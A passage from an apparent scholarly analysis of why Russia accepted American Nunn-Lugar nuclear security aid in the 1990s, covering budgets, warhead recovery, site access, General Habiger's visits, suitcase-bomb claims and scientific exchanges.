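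None of these thefts involved a warhead, and GAO estimated that none was large enough for a bomb. Washington still learned a lot from them, because most had been exposed by chance or by a clumsy attempt to find a buyer rather than by Russia's nuclear material accounts.

All these cases came to light after June 1992, when Russia signed the umbrella agreement. At that point, American officials had suspicions but little proof. According to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), the CIA judged in September 1991 that controls over Soviet strategic weapons were generally adequate unless something like a nationwide civil war broke out. Dick Cheney's figure of 250 loose warheads, three months later, came from arithmetic rather than intelligence. When Chelyabinsk-70 sought American aid in early 1992, a laboratory official named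 Nikitin denied that any of its scientists had left. He complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid* that the American secretary of state's talk of a "brain drain" was encouraging people to think about it.

Russia's weakness was only partly visible in 1992. Anyone could see that the Soviet state had collapsed, but the gaps in security at nuclear sites were still largely a Russian secret, and in some places Moscow did not know about them either. By 1995 the weakness was much more visible. On 20 January, about a month after the Prague seizure, Russia agreed to American-funded improvements at four high-risk nuclear facilities, after turning down or ignoring several earlier offers. The seizure may have helped, though American and Russian laboratories had also just shown at the Kurchatov Institute that they could work together.

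### Empty budgets

Minatom's weapons laboratories were badly short of money. In July 1993, Mikhailov (1993) wrote to Yeltsin about unpaid salaries at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, and put the laboratories' debt at 9.5 billion roubles. He asked for that sum within days, and for another 6 billion roubles every month to pay staff ten times the minimum wage.

Two years later Arzamas-16 was still short of money. S. Sulakshin, the subcommittee chairman, described "catastrophic" falls in income there in his *Government Telegram* (1995). He reported that the laboratory had received only half the money due to it by mid-June and could not pay May's salaries, and that its staff were holding protest meetings. He warned that the safety of the nuclear arsenal was in danger, partly because the people working with nuclear material were in despair.

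Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, died in his office at the end of October 1996, apparently by suicide. His staff had gone unpaid for five months, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Scientists Appeal to Russian Government* (1996). His deputy told The Independent that the laboratory had written to the president, the parliament and the prime minister and received no reply.

These documents are good evidence of a crisis, but they do not quite show that Russia was unable to pay. At roughly 1,000 roubles to the dollar, the debt that Mikhailov reported in 1993 came to about $10 million, which a state with thousands of nuclear weapons could have found if it had made the laboratories a priority. Yeltsin had ordered high salaries for the weapons scientists in February 1992, but Mikhailov and Sulakshin both complained that the government was not carrying out his orders. Both blamed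 the Finance Ministry, which Sulakshin accused of "sabotage".

Harold Smith, who oversaw Nunn-Lugar at the Pentagon from 1993 to 1998, thought priorities were also part of the problem. He argued in *Consolidating Threat Reduction* that the Kremlin would not spend its scarce resources on something as unproductive as better storage for weapons it no longer needed. Whether Russia could not pay or would not hardly matters for the decision rule, because the chance of disaster without foreign help stayed high either way.

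A bigger difficulty is that Nunn-Lugar would not have paid most of these salaries, since the aid came mainly as equipment. Mikhailov proposed that Minatom raise the money by selling highly enriched uranium to the US Energy Department. Minatom expected $240 million from the sale, which would let it fund the laboratories without waiting for the Finance Ministry. Mikhailov complained that the Finance Ministry was blocking the sale too.

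The aid did relieve the budget in other ways. In June 1992 Mikhailov told parliament that the first agreements were worth $100 million, or 40 billion roubles, and would take a significant burden off the budget. By December the Americans were also promising weapons-dismantling equipment that the Defence Ministry did not have, such as steel cutters, guillotines and arc torches. Money therefore gave ministers a reason to accept help, but the salary crisis better explains how the weakness arose than why Russia let foreigners see it.

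### The warheads abroad

Moscow's wish to recover the strategic warheads is better documented. In January 1992 Yeltsin told Secretary of State James Baker that Russia was considering secretly disabling the missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by having technicians swap a minor component during routine maintenance. Blanton and Savranskaya published the American record of the meeting. Yeltsin was describing possible sabotage to a government that had been the enemy until a few weeks earlier, and he presumably expected sympathy.

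One reason Russia accepted American help was that both governments wanted to keep Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan from becoming nuclear powers. On this question, Russia and the United States were closer to each other than either was to Ukraine, whose government publicly claimed ownership of the weapons on its territory. In November 1992 Yeltsin told Nunn and Lugar that he doubted Ukraine would keep its promise to give them up. The Russian parliament ratified the START treaty on strategic weapons that autumn by 157 votes to 1, but barred Russia from carrying it out until the other three states had also ratified it and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April 1993 Yeltsin declared that becoming the only nuclear successor to the Soviet Union was Russia's main foreign policy goal.

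According to Harahan, Alexei Arbatov, deputy chairman of the parliament's defence committee, thought that two considerations had persuaded Russia to accept the American aid. One was the safety of warheads in transit. The other, which he considered more important, was that Nunn and Lugar had publicly offered to help Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan with dismantling if they ratified the treaties. Russia would support almost any foreign programme that brought the warheads back to Russia.

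Arbatov's argument explains why Russia wanted Nunn-Lugar to exist. It explains less well why Russia took part, since Washington could have paid Ukraine without sending anything to Moscow. Russia had a reason to take part because warheads leaving Ukraine had to travel by rail to Russian depots in the care of the 12th GUMO. Aid that made Russian railcars and containers safer therefore also helped remove the warheads from Ukraine. Maslin wrote in *Greetings to Participants of the 25th Anniversary Reunion of the Nunn-Lugar Programs* (2016) that American-funded equipment had played an important role in the withdrawal.

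That can be true only of the strategic warheads. Maslin dated the return of the tactical warheads to May 1992, a month before the umbrella agreement. The first armoured blankets arrived in July. The Tver railcar plant did not start installing the American kits until January 1994, and it finished the 100 cargo cars and 15 guard cars in April 1996. The last strategic warheads left Belarus in November 1996.

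The urgency did not last for everyone. In September 1994 Vitaly Kataev, a Russian missile expert, wrote a paper pointing out that warheads had a permitted life of twelve years and became dangerous afterwards. Some of those in Ukraine were close to the limit. He suggested that Moscow stop asking for them, because Ukraine would soon ask Russia to take them away and would have to pay for it. If others in Moscow shared his confidence, the need to recover the warheads is a better explanation for why the cooperation began than for why it grew after 1994, when most of the new work concerned loose nuclear material inside Russia.

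### The risk of spying

Smith assumes that the Russians expected to find American sensors hidden in the containers and railcars. In his account, they overcame that fear because of Russia's "intense desire" to control the warheads and an American decision not to use the programme to collect intelligence under any circumstances.

Smith was an American official describing his own side's conduct, and he wrote his article to persuade Russia to open more of its warhead storage. His account may well be accurate, since hiding sensors would have risked a programme that Washington badly wanted for information it could partly get in other ways. But Russian officials could not confirm that the Americans had decided against hiding sensors, and an American government that was spying would have given them the same assurance.

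Mikhailov and the foreign minister promised parliament that Minatom's specialists would inspect all equipment entering and leaving the country under the agreements. When the Pentagon sent a prototype railcar back to Russia in 1993, Russian security officers examined it before a Russian factory installed the kits. Precautions like these reduce the harm a rival can do, whatever its intentions.

A ban on secretly collecting information also would not have covered what American visitors saw openly. President Clinton's science advisers drew on those observations for their 1995 report.

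Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, did not take American restraint for granted. In a memorandum of 16 March 1992, three months before the umbrella agreement, he reported information that the Americans still hoped to conduct a full "inventory" of Russia's nuclear arsenal and later to place the weapons under American control (Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, 1992). The memorandum is addressed to the first deputy premier, Yegor Gaidar, although Blanton and Savranskaya describe it as a letter to Yeltsin.

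Primakov generally supported the government's plans and called the creation of a Russian group to coordinate the elimination of nuclear weapons timely and necessary. He advised keeping the negotiations on protecting nuclear material and not emphasising accounting. A government can accept a fence without revealing how much material is behind it, but an accounting system is designed to record that amount. Primakov was judging each kind of information separately, as the decision rule recommends.

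He also suggested inviting other countries to help. Britain was offering equipment for transporting warheads, and France was willing to coordinate European assistance. He argued that more donors would mean more aid and would push Washington towards programmes that benefited both sides instead of serving as propaganda. He even thought Russia could exchange information with the Americans on the environmental aspects of dismantling weapons.

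Primakov was partly right about the inventory, since the United States did want to know what Russia had. In September 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that each country would give the other figures on its total stocks of warheads and weapons-usable material. But no document in this collection shows a plan to take control of Russian weapons.

The domestic security service was at least as suspicious. *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership* (Bukharin 2003) explains that its officers believed Western agencies were exploiting Russia's new openness, and that one of its internal reports from the mid-1990s named nuclear facilities as one of those agencies' long-term targets. But the service was poorly placed to object. Between 1991 and 1999 it was repeatedly reorganised and had eight directors. It lost many of its best officers to retirement or business, and it had little political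 influence until late in the decade. Its policy on foreign visitors was fairly liberal in those early years and hardened only later.

The Russian officials responsible for judging the risk of exploitation thought it was considerable, which counts against the idea that Russia accepted American help because exploitation looked unlikely. Russia accepted it because other officials valued the aid, kept the most sensitive information out of the deal, and for a few years had more influence than the officials who judged the risk.

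### Who wanted the deal

Maslin was the most important of those officials on the military side. Bill Moon, who managed Nunn-Lugar projects for the Pentagon, remembered him as "very proactive" and as the leader in Russia on transport security. He had an obvious interest in the aid, because his directorate had more warheads to move than ever, its equipment was ageing, and the government was paying its officers late. The railcar kits, computers and protective suits helped him do his job.

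Maslin also had the standing to argue for it. In *PIR Center's exclusive interview with Vladimir Verkhovtsev*, published in 2022, Verkhovtsev says that the chief of the General Staff, after retiring, named Maslin as one of only two generals he trusted completely. Verkhovtsev, who later commanded the 12th GUMO himself, was then on the General Staff and often argued with Maslin. He recalls that Maslin spent a long time promoting two further agreements, one on the safe storage of warheads and one on their safe transport, against many opponents. In 1995, a month before US Defense Secretary William Perry was due in Moscow, the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, discovered that he had nothing to sign with him. His staff mentioned Maslin's two agreements but warned that they were "slippery", and Grachev decided on the spot to sign them.

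Verkhovtsev told this story 27 years later, on what would have been his friend's 85th birthday, so some details may be embellished. If it is broadly right, one of Russia's larger steps towards openness about its warheads depended on a minister's need for a ceremony. Maslin had weighed the risks and benefits long before, but no such estimate seems to have decided the matter.

Smith credits Maslin with carrying "the message of trust" to anyone in Moscow who would listen. But Smith also writes that the aid looked different to the commander of a single storage site, who belonged to an elite corps that had guarded its weapons successfully for half a century. Foreign experts would now inspect his command, and he could expect them to find faults that would reach his superiors and damage his career.

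At Minatom, Mikhailov was a less willing partner. Harahan calls him a strident nationalist with a xenophobic attitude to the United States. But his ministry had much to gain. It signed for Russia on the first projects, including those that helped the Defence Ministry move warheads, and the Americans were offering it thousands of storage containers and the design of a large new storage building. Mikhailov wanted American equipment and money but not American inspectors. He told parliament that he had obtained this, and that Russia had rejected any American monitoring of its military research or of the dismantling itself.

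Mikhailov told parliament that no American would enter a secret facility. He had good reason to sound tough, because the deputies suspected a trap, and one remarked that the only free cheese is in a mousetrap. He did not mention that the umbrella agreement provided for American checks on site "if possible". He could accept that wording and still make his statement to parliament because he expected to decide what was possible.

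Public denial had a similar use. By insisting that nothing was wrong, he and Maslin could accept help without officially admitting a weakness, which limited the damage to Russia's standing. Many Russians still hold that position. A posting by the National Security Archive (2013) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Russians "strongly deny" that the uranium they sold to the United States had ever been insecure.

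### Could Russia have refused?

The simplest alternative explanation is that Russia had no real choice. Its economy was collapsing, its government depended on Western goodwill, and a state in that position accepts what a richer one offers. If that is right, we can learn very little from the Russian case about when disclosing weaknesses benefits a state.

Russia resisted American help with protecting its nuclear material between 1992 and 1994. The Natural Resources Defense Council describes three American offers, worth $30 million in all. The first was to demonstrate modern accounting methods at two facilities. Russia proposed a production line at Elektrostal that made low-enriched fuel, which cannot be used in a bomb. The Americans asked for the line that made highly enriched fuel instead, and Russia refused because that line supplied its navy. The Americans then offered to improve the accounting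 at the plant that would dilute weapons uranium for sale. Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, installed its own system and said it did not need help. Finally, the Americans invited Russia to name the sites that most needed quick repairs, and Russia never replied.

Russia had a choice about which help to accept, even during the worst of its budget crisis. It took what it wanted for its warheads and turned away help that would have shown outsiders its naval fuel. Primakov also assumed that Russia could bargain when he advised finding other donors.

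Some of the American offers were poor, and refusing them took less independence than refusing cash would have. The Pentagon spent almost $20 million on bulldozers and other heavy machinery for a storage site that Russia had already cleared, and Russia had plenty of bulldozers of its own. Minatom officials ridiculed a programme that gave nearly all its money to American contractors.

Dependence also fits the later record better. The laboratories grew more desperate after 1993, and by January 1995 Russia was accepting improvements at sites where it had previously shown no interest. Even then, the production line it opened to American help at Elektrostal made fuel for breeder reactors, not for the navy. Poverty seems to have widened the range of help Russia would accept while leaving it able to refuse. Individual institutes probably had less freedom to refuse than the state, since a laboratory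 that could not pay its staff had few other sources of help.

Maslin wrote in 2016 that Russia could have done the work alone, just as the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb four years after the Second World War, but that it would have taken far longer, raised the risk of an environmental catastrophe and cost a colossal amount. A proud general might have written this even if it were untrue, but it fits the way Russia chose among the American offers.

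## What Russia showed and what it kept closed

Russia kept much of its nuclear complex closed to Americans in the 1990s, even under Nunn-Lugar. Ten years after the umbrella agreement, American specialists still could not enter about three-quarters of the buildings in Russia's weapons complex that they wanted to protect. The 12th GUMO had not even told them how many warhead storage sites it had.

Russia disclosed its custody weakness in several ways, and some revealed much more than others. From least to most revealing, a government can:

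1. Admit a general problem. The rival learns that something is wrong, but not where.
2. Accept equipment. The size of the order gives the rival a rough idea of how much needs fixing.
3. Show a perimeter. Visitors learn where a site is and how its fences, gates and guard posts work.
4. Admit specialists to a building. They learn what material it holds and how a thief or an attacker could reach it.
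5. Reveal warhead numbers or designs. This tells the rival about fighting power as well as custody.

Russia did not take these steps in order. It accepted armoured blankets and railcar kits in 1992, while its officials still insisted that its storage sites were secure, and made its plainest public admissions years later. It kept the fifth kind of information largely to itself. Unclassified American estimates of its warheads still ranged from 18,000 to 25,000 in 2003, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

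A government can accept equipment while revealing very little, as Russia did with an order for fencing. The 12th GUMO told the Pentagon that it needed 123 kilometres of fence for 52 locations, but did not say where they were or how many storage sites they contained. The Pentagon planned its aid from those two numbers and began delivering the fence in late 1997. Russia had agreed to install it at its own expense, and by spring 2002 it reported having installed 42 kilometres. Most of the fence went unused because installation cost about $1 million a kilometre and the Pentagon refused to pay for work that Russian secrecy kept it from seeing.

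### Where the Americans could go

In February 2001 GAO reported how many of the Russian buildings that needed better protection for weapons-usable material were open to American project teams.

| Type of site | Buildings | Open to US teams | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 89 | 78 | 11 | 12% |
| Naval fuel | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| Weapons laboratories | 127 | 34 | 93 | 73% |
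| **Total** | **252** | **148** | **104** | **41%** |

The "weapons laboratories" here include the production plants in the closed cities and the four plants that assemble and dismantle warheads. Counting buildings makes Russia look more open than it was, because some buildings in the weapons complex held several tonnes of material each, and the 104 closed buildings held hundreds of tonnes in total.

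Little had changed two years later. By January 2003 the Energy Department had, or expected to get, access to 35 of the 133 buildings it now counted in the weapons complex. It had finished work at 14 of them, compared with 85 of 110 at civilian and naval fuel sites. It had not started work at any of the four assembly plants.

Russia therefore gave the least access to the sites that held most of the material, which were also the sites where it had the most to hide. Minatom cited national security and the law on state secrets. Under the decision rule, a visit to a weapons plant could do more damage (a higher X) than a visit to a research institute, but help at the plant would also have protected more material. Refusing access makes sense if officials valued the secrets more than the extra protection, or believed that the fences around the closed cities already kept the material safe. Russian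 officials told GAO they were very unlikely ever to admit Americans to the most sensitive areas, which suggests that more aid would not have changed their minds.

But secrecy does not explain the whole pattern. The Russian navy asked the Energy Department in 1998 to help protect its warheads, and by January 2003 the department had improved security at 33 of 36 navy warhead sites. Most were operational sites, such as piers where crews loaded nuclear weapons onto submarines. An enemy would presumably be at least as interested in those piers as in a depot. Yet the Americans had visited 24 of the 33 sites, while the 12th GUMO had let the Pentagon into only two of its storage sites, both as demonstrations.

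American officials suggested that the Russian navy found it easier to admit the Energy Department's civilian experts than the 12th GUMO did to admit Pentagon military staff. They also thought Russian law might treat storage sites as more sensitive than operational ones. Washington itself limited the navy work in January 2003, when new guidelines stopped further aid to most operational sites because officials feared that it would strengthen Russia's nuclear forces.

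### Protection without access

The American project team could not enter some of the buildings at Sarov, the weapons laboratory formerly called Arzamas-16, so it gave the staff there security equipment to install themselves. A panel of experts from the American laboratories concluded that security had improved a little but that the risk of theft remained high. The panel generally relied on project documents and interviews rather than visits, so it may have underestimated the staff's work.

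At the Elektrostal fuel plant, Minatom still kept the Americans away from the navy's highly enriched fuel and limited them to protecting low-enriched uranium, which posed little risk if stolen. The Energy Department eventually decided to sign no new contracts there until it had better access. The navy had opened all of its fuel storage buildings on GAO's list. The Americans could probably learn more about naval fuel from a factory than from a storeroom, but which organisation was in charge also seems to have mattered.

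The Energy Department also spent about $1 million on a full security system for a building at Chelyabinsk-70 that no department staff had entered. The department could not confirm that the system had been installed.

Some weapons sites offered a view of the perimeter instead. Access to the perimeter does little to help protect loose material, because an employee who steals uranium can leave through the gate with everyone else. Locks and alarms work better close to the material. The expert panel found that new systems at the Petersburg Nuclear Physics Institute and the Bochvar Institute did not meet its standard because they were at the edge of the site.

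At warhead storage sites, most of the planned improvements were to fences, gates and guard posts, and American officials said they did not need to enter the bunkers. The request the 12th GUMO was refusing was therefore more modest than the one Minatom was refusing.

Access also let outsiders see whether site staff were using the new equipment properly. GAO's staff toured nine sites and found problems at three. One left the gate to its central store open all day so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards did nothing when the visitors set off the metal detectors. The third kept material in old containers while some of the stronger American ones stood empty. The Americans later accepted photographs of installed equipment in some cases, but a photograph would probably not have shown that guards were ignoring the metal detectors. Nobody outside Russia could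 tell whether the closed buildings were run any better.

### What General Habiger saw

Russia showed several of its warhead stores to General Eugene Habiger, who commanded America's strategic nuclear forces. In spring 1997 Habiger took General Igor Sergeyev, the head of Russia's missile forces, into a warhead storage area in Wyoming. "I didn't ask anybody, I just did it," he says in *Interview with Defense Writer's Group* (1998). He hoped Sergeyev would return the favour.

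Habiger visited a missile base at Kostroma, north-east of Moscow, in October, by which time Sergeyev had become defence minister. He described the visit to reporters in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997). He went into a bunker and saw eight warheads mounted on the upper stage of a missile. Opening a bunker required a written order from a colonel and three people, compared with two in the United States. When he asked on the spur of the moment how the guards would respond to an attack, they issued ammunition and drove out an armoured personnel carrier.

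In June 1998 Habiger visited five more sites. Arms Control Today's *Habiger Praises Russian Nuclear Security* (1998) lists them as two missile bases, a bomber base, a naval base and a national warhead depot at Saratov. He entered storage areas at four of the five and returned confident that the weapons were secure.

Another American general, Bill Odom, was sceptical because the Russians could choose the sites and drill the guards beforehand. Habiger replied in Frontline's *General Eugene Habiger* that he had asked whether he was seeing the best sites, and senior officers had told him the sites were "about the middle of the road". He believed them because he had come to know them. But his answer relied on the word of Russian officers, and Odom was questioning whether they would show Americans the truth.

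How much a visit reveals depends on who picks the sites. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Russia had 100 warhead stores and guarded 20 of them badly. A visitor who picked five at random would have about a one in three chance of seeing only well-guarded ones. If Russia guarded 50 badly, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent. Five well-guarded sites picked at random would therefore be strong evidence against a widespread problem but weak evidence against a smaller one. If Russia picked the sites, the visitor could see five well-guarded ones even if the other 95 were badly guarded.

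Habiger's visits showed that Russia could guard some of its warheads well. The guards' drill is fairly good evidence of this, since he had not announced it in advance. The commander of the rocket forces also showed him a computer screen that supposedly listed the location of every weapon in the force, but this was weaker evidence because the screen was in Russian, which Habiger could not read.

Habiger's visits also did not reveal some serious problems. When a reporter asked him in 1997 whether the soldiers had complained about not being paid, he said no. That same year the 12th GUMO closed a storage site because its workers were on hunger strike, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Annual Report to Congress on the Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear* (2002). The killing and attempted hijacking by 12th GUMO soldiers at Novaya Zemlya came three months after his second tour.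 Habiger also acknowledged in 1997 that he had learned nothing directly about the security of tactical weapons.

Russia let an American general into its bunkers but kept Pentagon engineers away from the fences of most of its storage sites. A general on a tour mostly sees how well the guards perform, while an engineer who comes to improve a site has to look for ways to break in. How much a visit reveals therefore depends on its purpose as well as on how far inside the visitor goes.

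### The missing "suitcase bombs"

In May 1997, Alexander Lebed told a visiting US congressional delegation that Russian officials could not find many of their small portable nuclear charges, which were designed for sabotage behind enemy lines. He repeated the claim on American television in September, and Russian officials had to answer it shortly before Habiger's first tour.

Lebed's numbers kept changing. According to *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose?* (Parrish, 1997), the delegation's leader remembered him saying that Russia had made 132 of these weapons and could find only 48. An American diplomatic cable about the same meeting put the number made at 100. Lebed later said that he had been dismissed before he could find out how many there were. Vladimir Denisov, who had led the search for Lebed, said that the weapons in Russia were in proper storage, but that he could not rule out that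 some remained in other former Soviet republics.

The official response changed too. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin called the claim "absolute absurdity" before the interview was broadcast, and said that Russia had all its nuclear weapons under control. RFE/RL (1997) reported that a government spokesman suggested the story was meant to weaken Russia in talks with the American vice president. Then General Igor Valynkin, by then commander of the 12th GUMO, went further, saying that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever made such weapons. He argued that they would need a new core every three months and that even the United States could not afford them. Mikhailov, still the atomic energy minister, also said that they had never existed.

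In fact, the United States had deployed about 300 small demolition charges of its own. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, a Pentagon spokesman said a week after Valynkin's denial that the Russian arsenal had contained similar weapons, though each took two people to carry. Valynkin later said that a designation Lebed had made public referred to a type of weapon that Russia had since eliminated, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suitcase Nukes* (2002). *Suitcase Nukes* concluded that Russia had probably not lost any portable weapons. It added that, without maintenance, any missing since the early 1990s would by then produce little or no nuclear explosion.

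Russian officials were therefore probably right that no weapons were missing. But they would almost certainly have said the same if some had been, so other governments could learn very little from their denial. They also denied that the weapons had ever existed, which made the more important assurance, that none were missing, harder to believe.

While its officials praised Russia's security in public, the Defence Ministry was privately accepting help to improve it. The first American fencing arrived within months of Valynkin's denial. In early 1998 the Pentagon announced that the ministry would host a centre where specialists would test security equipment and prepare it for shipment to warhead stores, according to a release published by the Acronym Institute. A government can want better fences without contradicting its claim that it has lost no warheads, but admitting that the fences are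 poor makes it harder to insist that a loss is impossible.

Russian officials became more open about the general problem after the financial crisis of 1998. At a press conference about American funding in February 1999, Valynkin said that "the greatest problem is the person who works with nuclear warheads". In 2000 he acknowledged that Russia depended on foreign aid to improve the security of its warhead sites, but said that nobody had ever tried to steal a warhead. The following month, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov said that some of Russia's nuclear material was in danger.

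Admitting a general problem helped justify foreign aid, but reporting a specific loss would have embarrassed whoever was responsible and probably brought little more money. Officials also objected to outside criticism. When an American scientific body reported in 1999 that nuclear material was less secure than previously thought, Minatom officials replied that some Russian safeguards were stricter than American ones, according to the Congressional Research Service.

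At least one official did admit to a large theft. Viktor Yerastov, who ran nuclear accounting at Minatom, said that in 1998 thieves in the Chelyabinsk region had taken enough material to make a bomb. The National Intelligence Council could not independently confirm the theft.

### The closed biological sites

Russia was even more secretive about its biological weapons sites, although Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. The Soviet Union had ratified the treaty banning such weapons and then secretly employed 60,000 people at more than 50 sites to develop them. By 2003 the United States and Russia had joint research projects at 49 Russian biological sites, according to GAO, but the Pentagon was working on security at only four. At two of those it had installed equipment to keep out intruders but had done nothing about theft by employees. At one former weapons site, a lock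 and a piece of string pressed into wax secured an area where dangerous pathogens were stored.

Russia refused the Pentagon access to the Health Ministry's five antiplague institutes, which studied diseases such as plague and anthrax. It also closed four Defence Ministry laboratories and a major institute for animal diseases. Pentagon officials said the Health Ministry feared that accepting help would amount to admitting that its institutes had taken part in the weapons programme. Russia was allowed to have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear laboratory that accepted a new fence admitted only to poor security, whereas an antiplague institute would also have been admitting that it had helped to break a treaty. In the decision rule, this means a higher R, the loss of standing. Yeltsin's general confession had not removed that loss for individual institutes.

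Russia may have had a worse reason for refusing. Christoff (2003), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, told Congress that American officials were concerned that research on offensive weapons might be continuing at the Defence Ministry's laboratories. Russia's refusal is consistent with that concern, but it could also have come from a wish to hide past violations, and the Iraqi case shows how dangerous it is to assume the worst.

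For comparison, Russia had declared a stockpile of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and international inspectors regularly visited the storage sites. Pentagon officials said this was why they had good access to the two sites they were helping to protect. More visitors could learn little that foreigners did not already know, so q, the chance that the rival already knew, was close to 1.

Other obstacles slowed the biological work. Nine Russian government bodies had authority over the sites, so there was no single body to negotiate an agreement with, and the Pentagon had treated biological security as a lower priority than nuclear security. But these problems do not explain why Russia closed particular sites. One of the four Defence Ministry laboratories, Kirov-200, did begin to open in 2002, after Senator Lugar helped start talks with its managers. By then Russia was transferring it to the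 Education Ministry, and the Pentagon expected security work could begin once it was a civilian institute.

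## How the two sides discussed weaknesses without giving away weapon secrets

Much of what an engineer needs to know to protect a nuclear warhead would also help an enemy defeat it. To design a lock that stops a thief from setting off a warhead, an engineer must know how its firing system works, and an enemy who knew that could look for ways to make the warhead fail in a war. A device that raises an alarm when someone moves a warhead also records where the warhead is. This kind of help could greatly lower the chance of disaster, but sharing the information needed to provide it could greatly raise X, the damage from exploitation in the decision rule.

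Equipment that stays outside the weapon can mostly be discussed without revealing weapon secrets. In May 1992, engineers at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories, showed a Russian delegation an armoured blanket that had stopped a bullet. A photograph of the demonstration appears in *Nuclear Weapons*, part of an online history by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS). The Russians could judge the blanket without saying anything about the warheads it would cover. The same was true of railcars and emergency vehicles.

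Containers for plutonium were less straightforward. The Americans were designing one for the plutonium cores of dismantled Russian warheads, and the design depended on the cores' size and how much heat they gave off. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker 2023) collects the memories of Russians and Americans who worked on such problems. In it, Jerry Freedman of Sandia recalls that the cores' size and heat were delicate subjects. He credits Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, with working out which issues the container really raised and dismissing the rest.

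Discussing other systems can reveal weapon secrets because they are tied into the weapon itself or the records kept about it. For example, a permissive action link is an electronic lock that prevents anyone from detonating a warhead without a code, and another device monitors a warhead's condition inside its container. Accounting systems pose a similar problem, which Primakov recognised when he advised negotiating about protection and playing down accounting.

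The two sides could work faster on less sensitive subjects. German Smirnov, the chief designer at VNIIA, a Moscow weapons institute, helped run a joint group on storing and transporting warheads. He said the group dealt with the least sensitive issues and could therefore deliver a great deal of equipment. Russian scientists first asked for help with dismantling warheads in December 1992, but the first formal workshop on doing so safely did not take place until June 2000.

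### Why complex technology is hard to share

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) offers a theory of which safety technologies nuclear rivals can share. It starts from the rivals' shared risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, which gives a state that knows how to prevent one a reason to help the others do the same. Yet the United States has helped some rivals much more than others.

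Ding argues that how much the two sides must share depends on how complex the technology is. A government can ship a simple device and let the recipient use it, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that engineers gain by building and testing things. For example, a drawing of a warhead monitor might show where to put a sensor, but not which sensors tend to raise false alarms on a moving train.

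Engineers therefore have to talk to each other, and secrets are most at risk in these conversations. A written report can go through a security review first, but an engineer answering a question has to decide immediately how much to say. People who have worked together know roughly what the other side can't discuss, and have some reason to trust it not to trick them into saying too much. Ding concludes that complex safety technology passes only between scientists who already have working relationships, while basic equipment can pass without such relationships.

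The decision rule assumed that a rival could help if it wanted to. If Ding is right, a government might benefit little from admitting a weakness even to a rival that wanted to help, because the two countries' engineers had never learned to talk to each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, citing American-Soviet cooperation on permissive action links.

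### From a joint nuclear test to joint symposia

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together on a large scale in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests but had not settled how to check each other's compliance. In May 1988 they agreed that each would set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while teams from both countries measured it. CNS's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* says that comparing the measurements enabled them to agree on verification, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

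During the preparations, Soviet specialists noticed that the cables for one measuring method might also pick up electromagnetic signals containing sensitive information. Evgeny Avrorin, a scientist from Chelyabinsk-70, told Hecker's roundtable that the specialists at first found it difficult to describe this worry without revealing the information they wanted to protect. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need.

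The filter worked because the two sides only had to agree on what the measurement required. They could then remove everything else without discussing what it might contain. Ilkaev took much the same approach to the plutonium container, and American negotiators had done so in the missile talks by proposing a sensor that would identify only banned missiles. This approach works less well when the useful information is itself the secret, as may be true of a lock's design.

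Avrorin thought the experiment had created the trust that all the later work depended on. Rodion Voznyuk, a colleague at Chelyabinsk-70, had expected the experiment's importance to fade. Some of the contacts lasted. Paul White of Los Alamos, who had met Russian specialists in the talks that prepared for the experiment, became his laboratory's representative for Nunn-Lugar in 1992.

That December, Russian specialists came to New Mexico to discuss containers and a storage building for plutonium, and asked for a separate conversation about dismantling warheads. They said that the work was going according to plan, but that certain issues might slow it down and some cooperation might help. Ilkaev mentioned several possible subjects and warned that both sides would have to manage such sensitive work carefully. With this mild admission of weakness, the Russians indicated where help might be welcome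 without saying that anything was wrong, and they could easily have dropped the subject if the Americans had reacted badly.

White reported the request to Washington but got no answer. Rather than wait, Sandia proposed a series of meetings on "surety", the laboratories' word for safety and security. One of its vice presidents set aside $1 million for work with the Russians. David Nokes, who ran the effort, recalled that a few officials in Washington were willing to approve it and none were willing to refuse.

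In July 1993 six Americans travelled to Ekaterinburg, where about 30 Russian specialists greeted them with a shout of "Colleagues!" The two sides agreed to hold joint workshops and thought a glossary would be useful. According to CNS's *Symposia*, they kept the meetings to subjects that were not specific to weapons, such as risk analysis, hazardous materials, human reliability and how machinery behaves in abnormal conditions. Engineers can discuss how to estimate the risk of a fire, for example, without describing the weapon it might damage.

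The first symposium, at Chelyabinsk-70 in October 1993, lasted five days and involved more than 170 people. Three more followed within a few months, including one at Arzamas-16, which none of the 23 American participants had visited before. By then the laboratories had also begun 40 small joint projects, worth $500,000 in total. The meetings helped persuade officials as well as scientists. Voznyuk said they let Russian security staff see that scientists could talk to Americans without breaking the rules.

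### What the warhead agreement allowed

The symposia were meant to fill the time until the governments could agree on something more formal. Russia presented a draft in October 1993, and negotiators needed only three short rounds of talks in 1994 to finish it. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Viktor Mikhailov signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX) that December. Its full text, *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994), covers three subjects:

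- the safety and security of warheads and their materials during dismantlement;
- the protection of warheads and their components "through external means";
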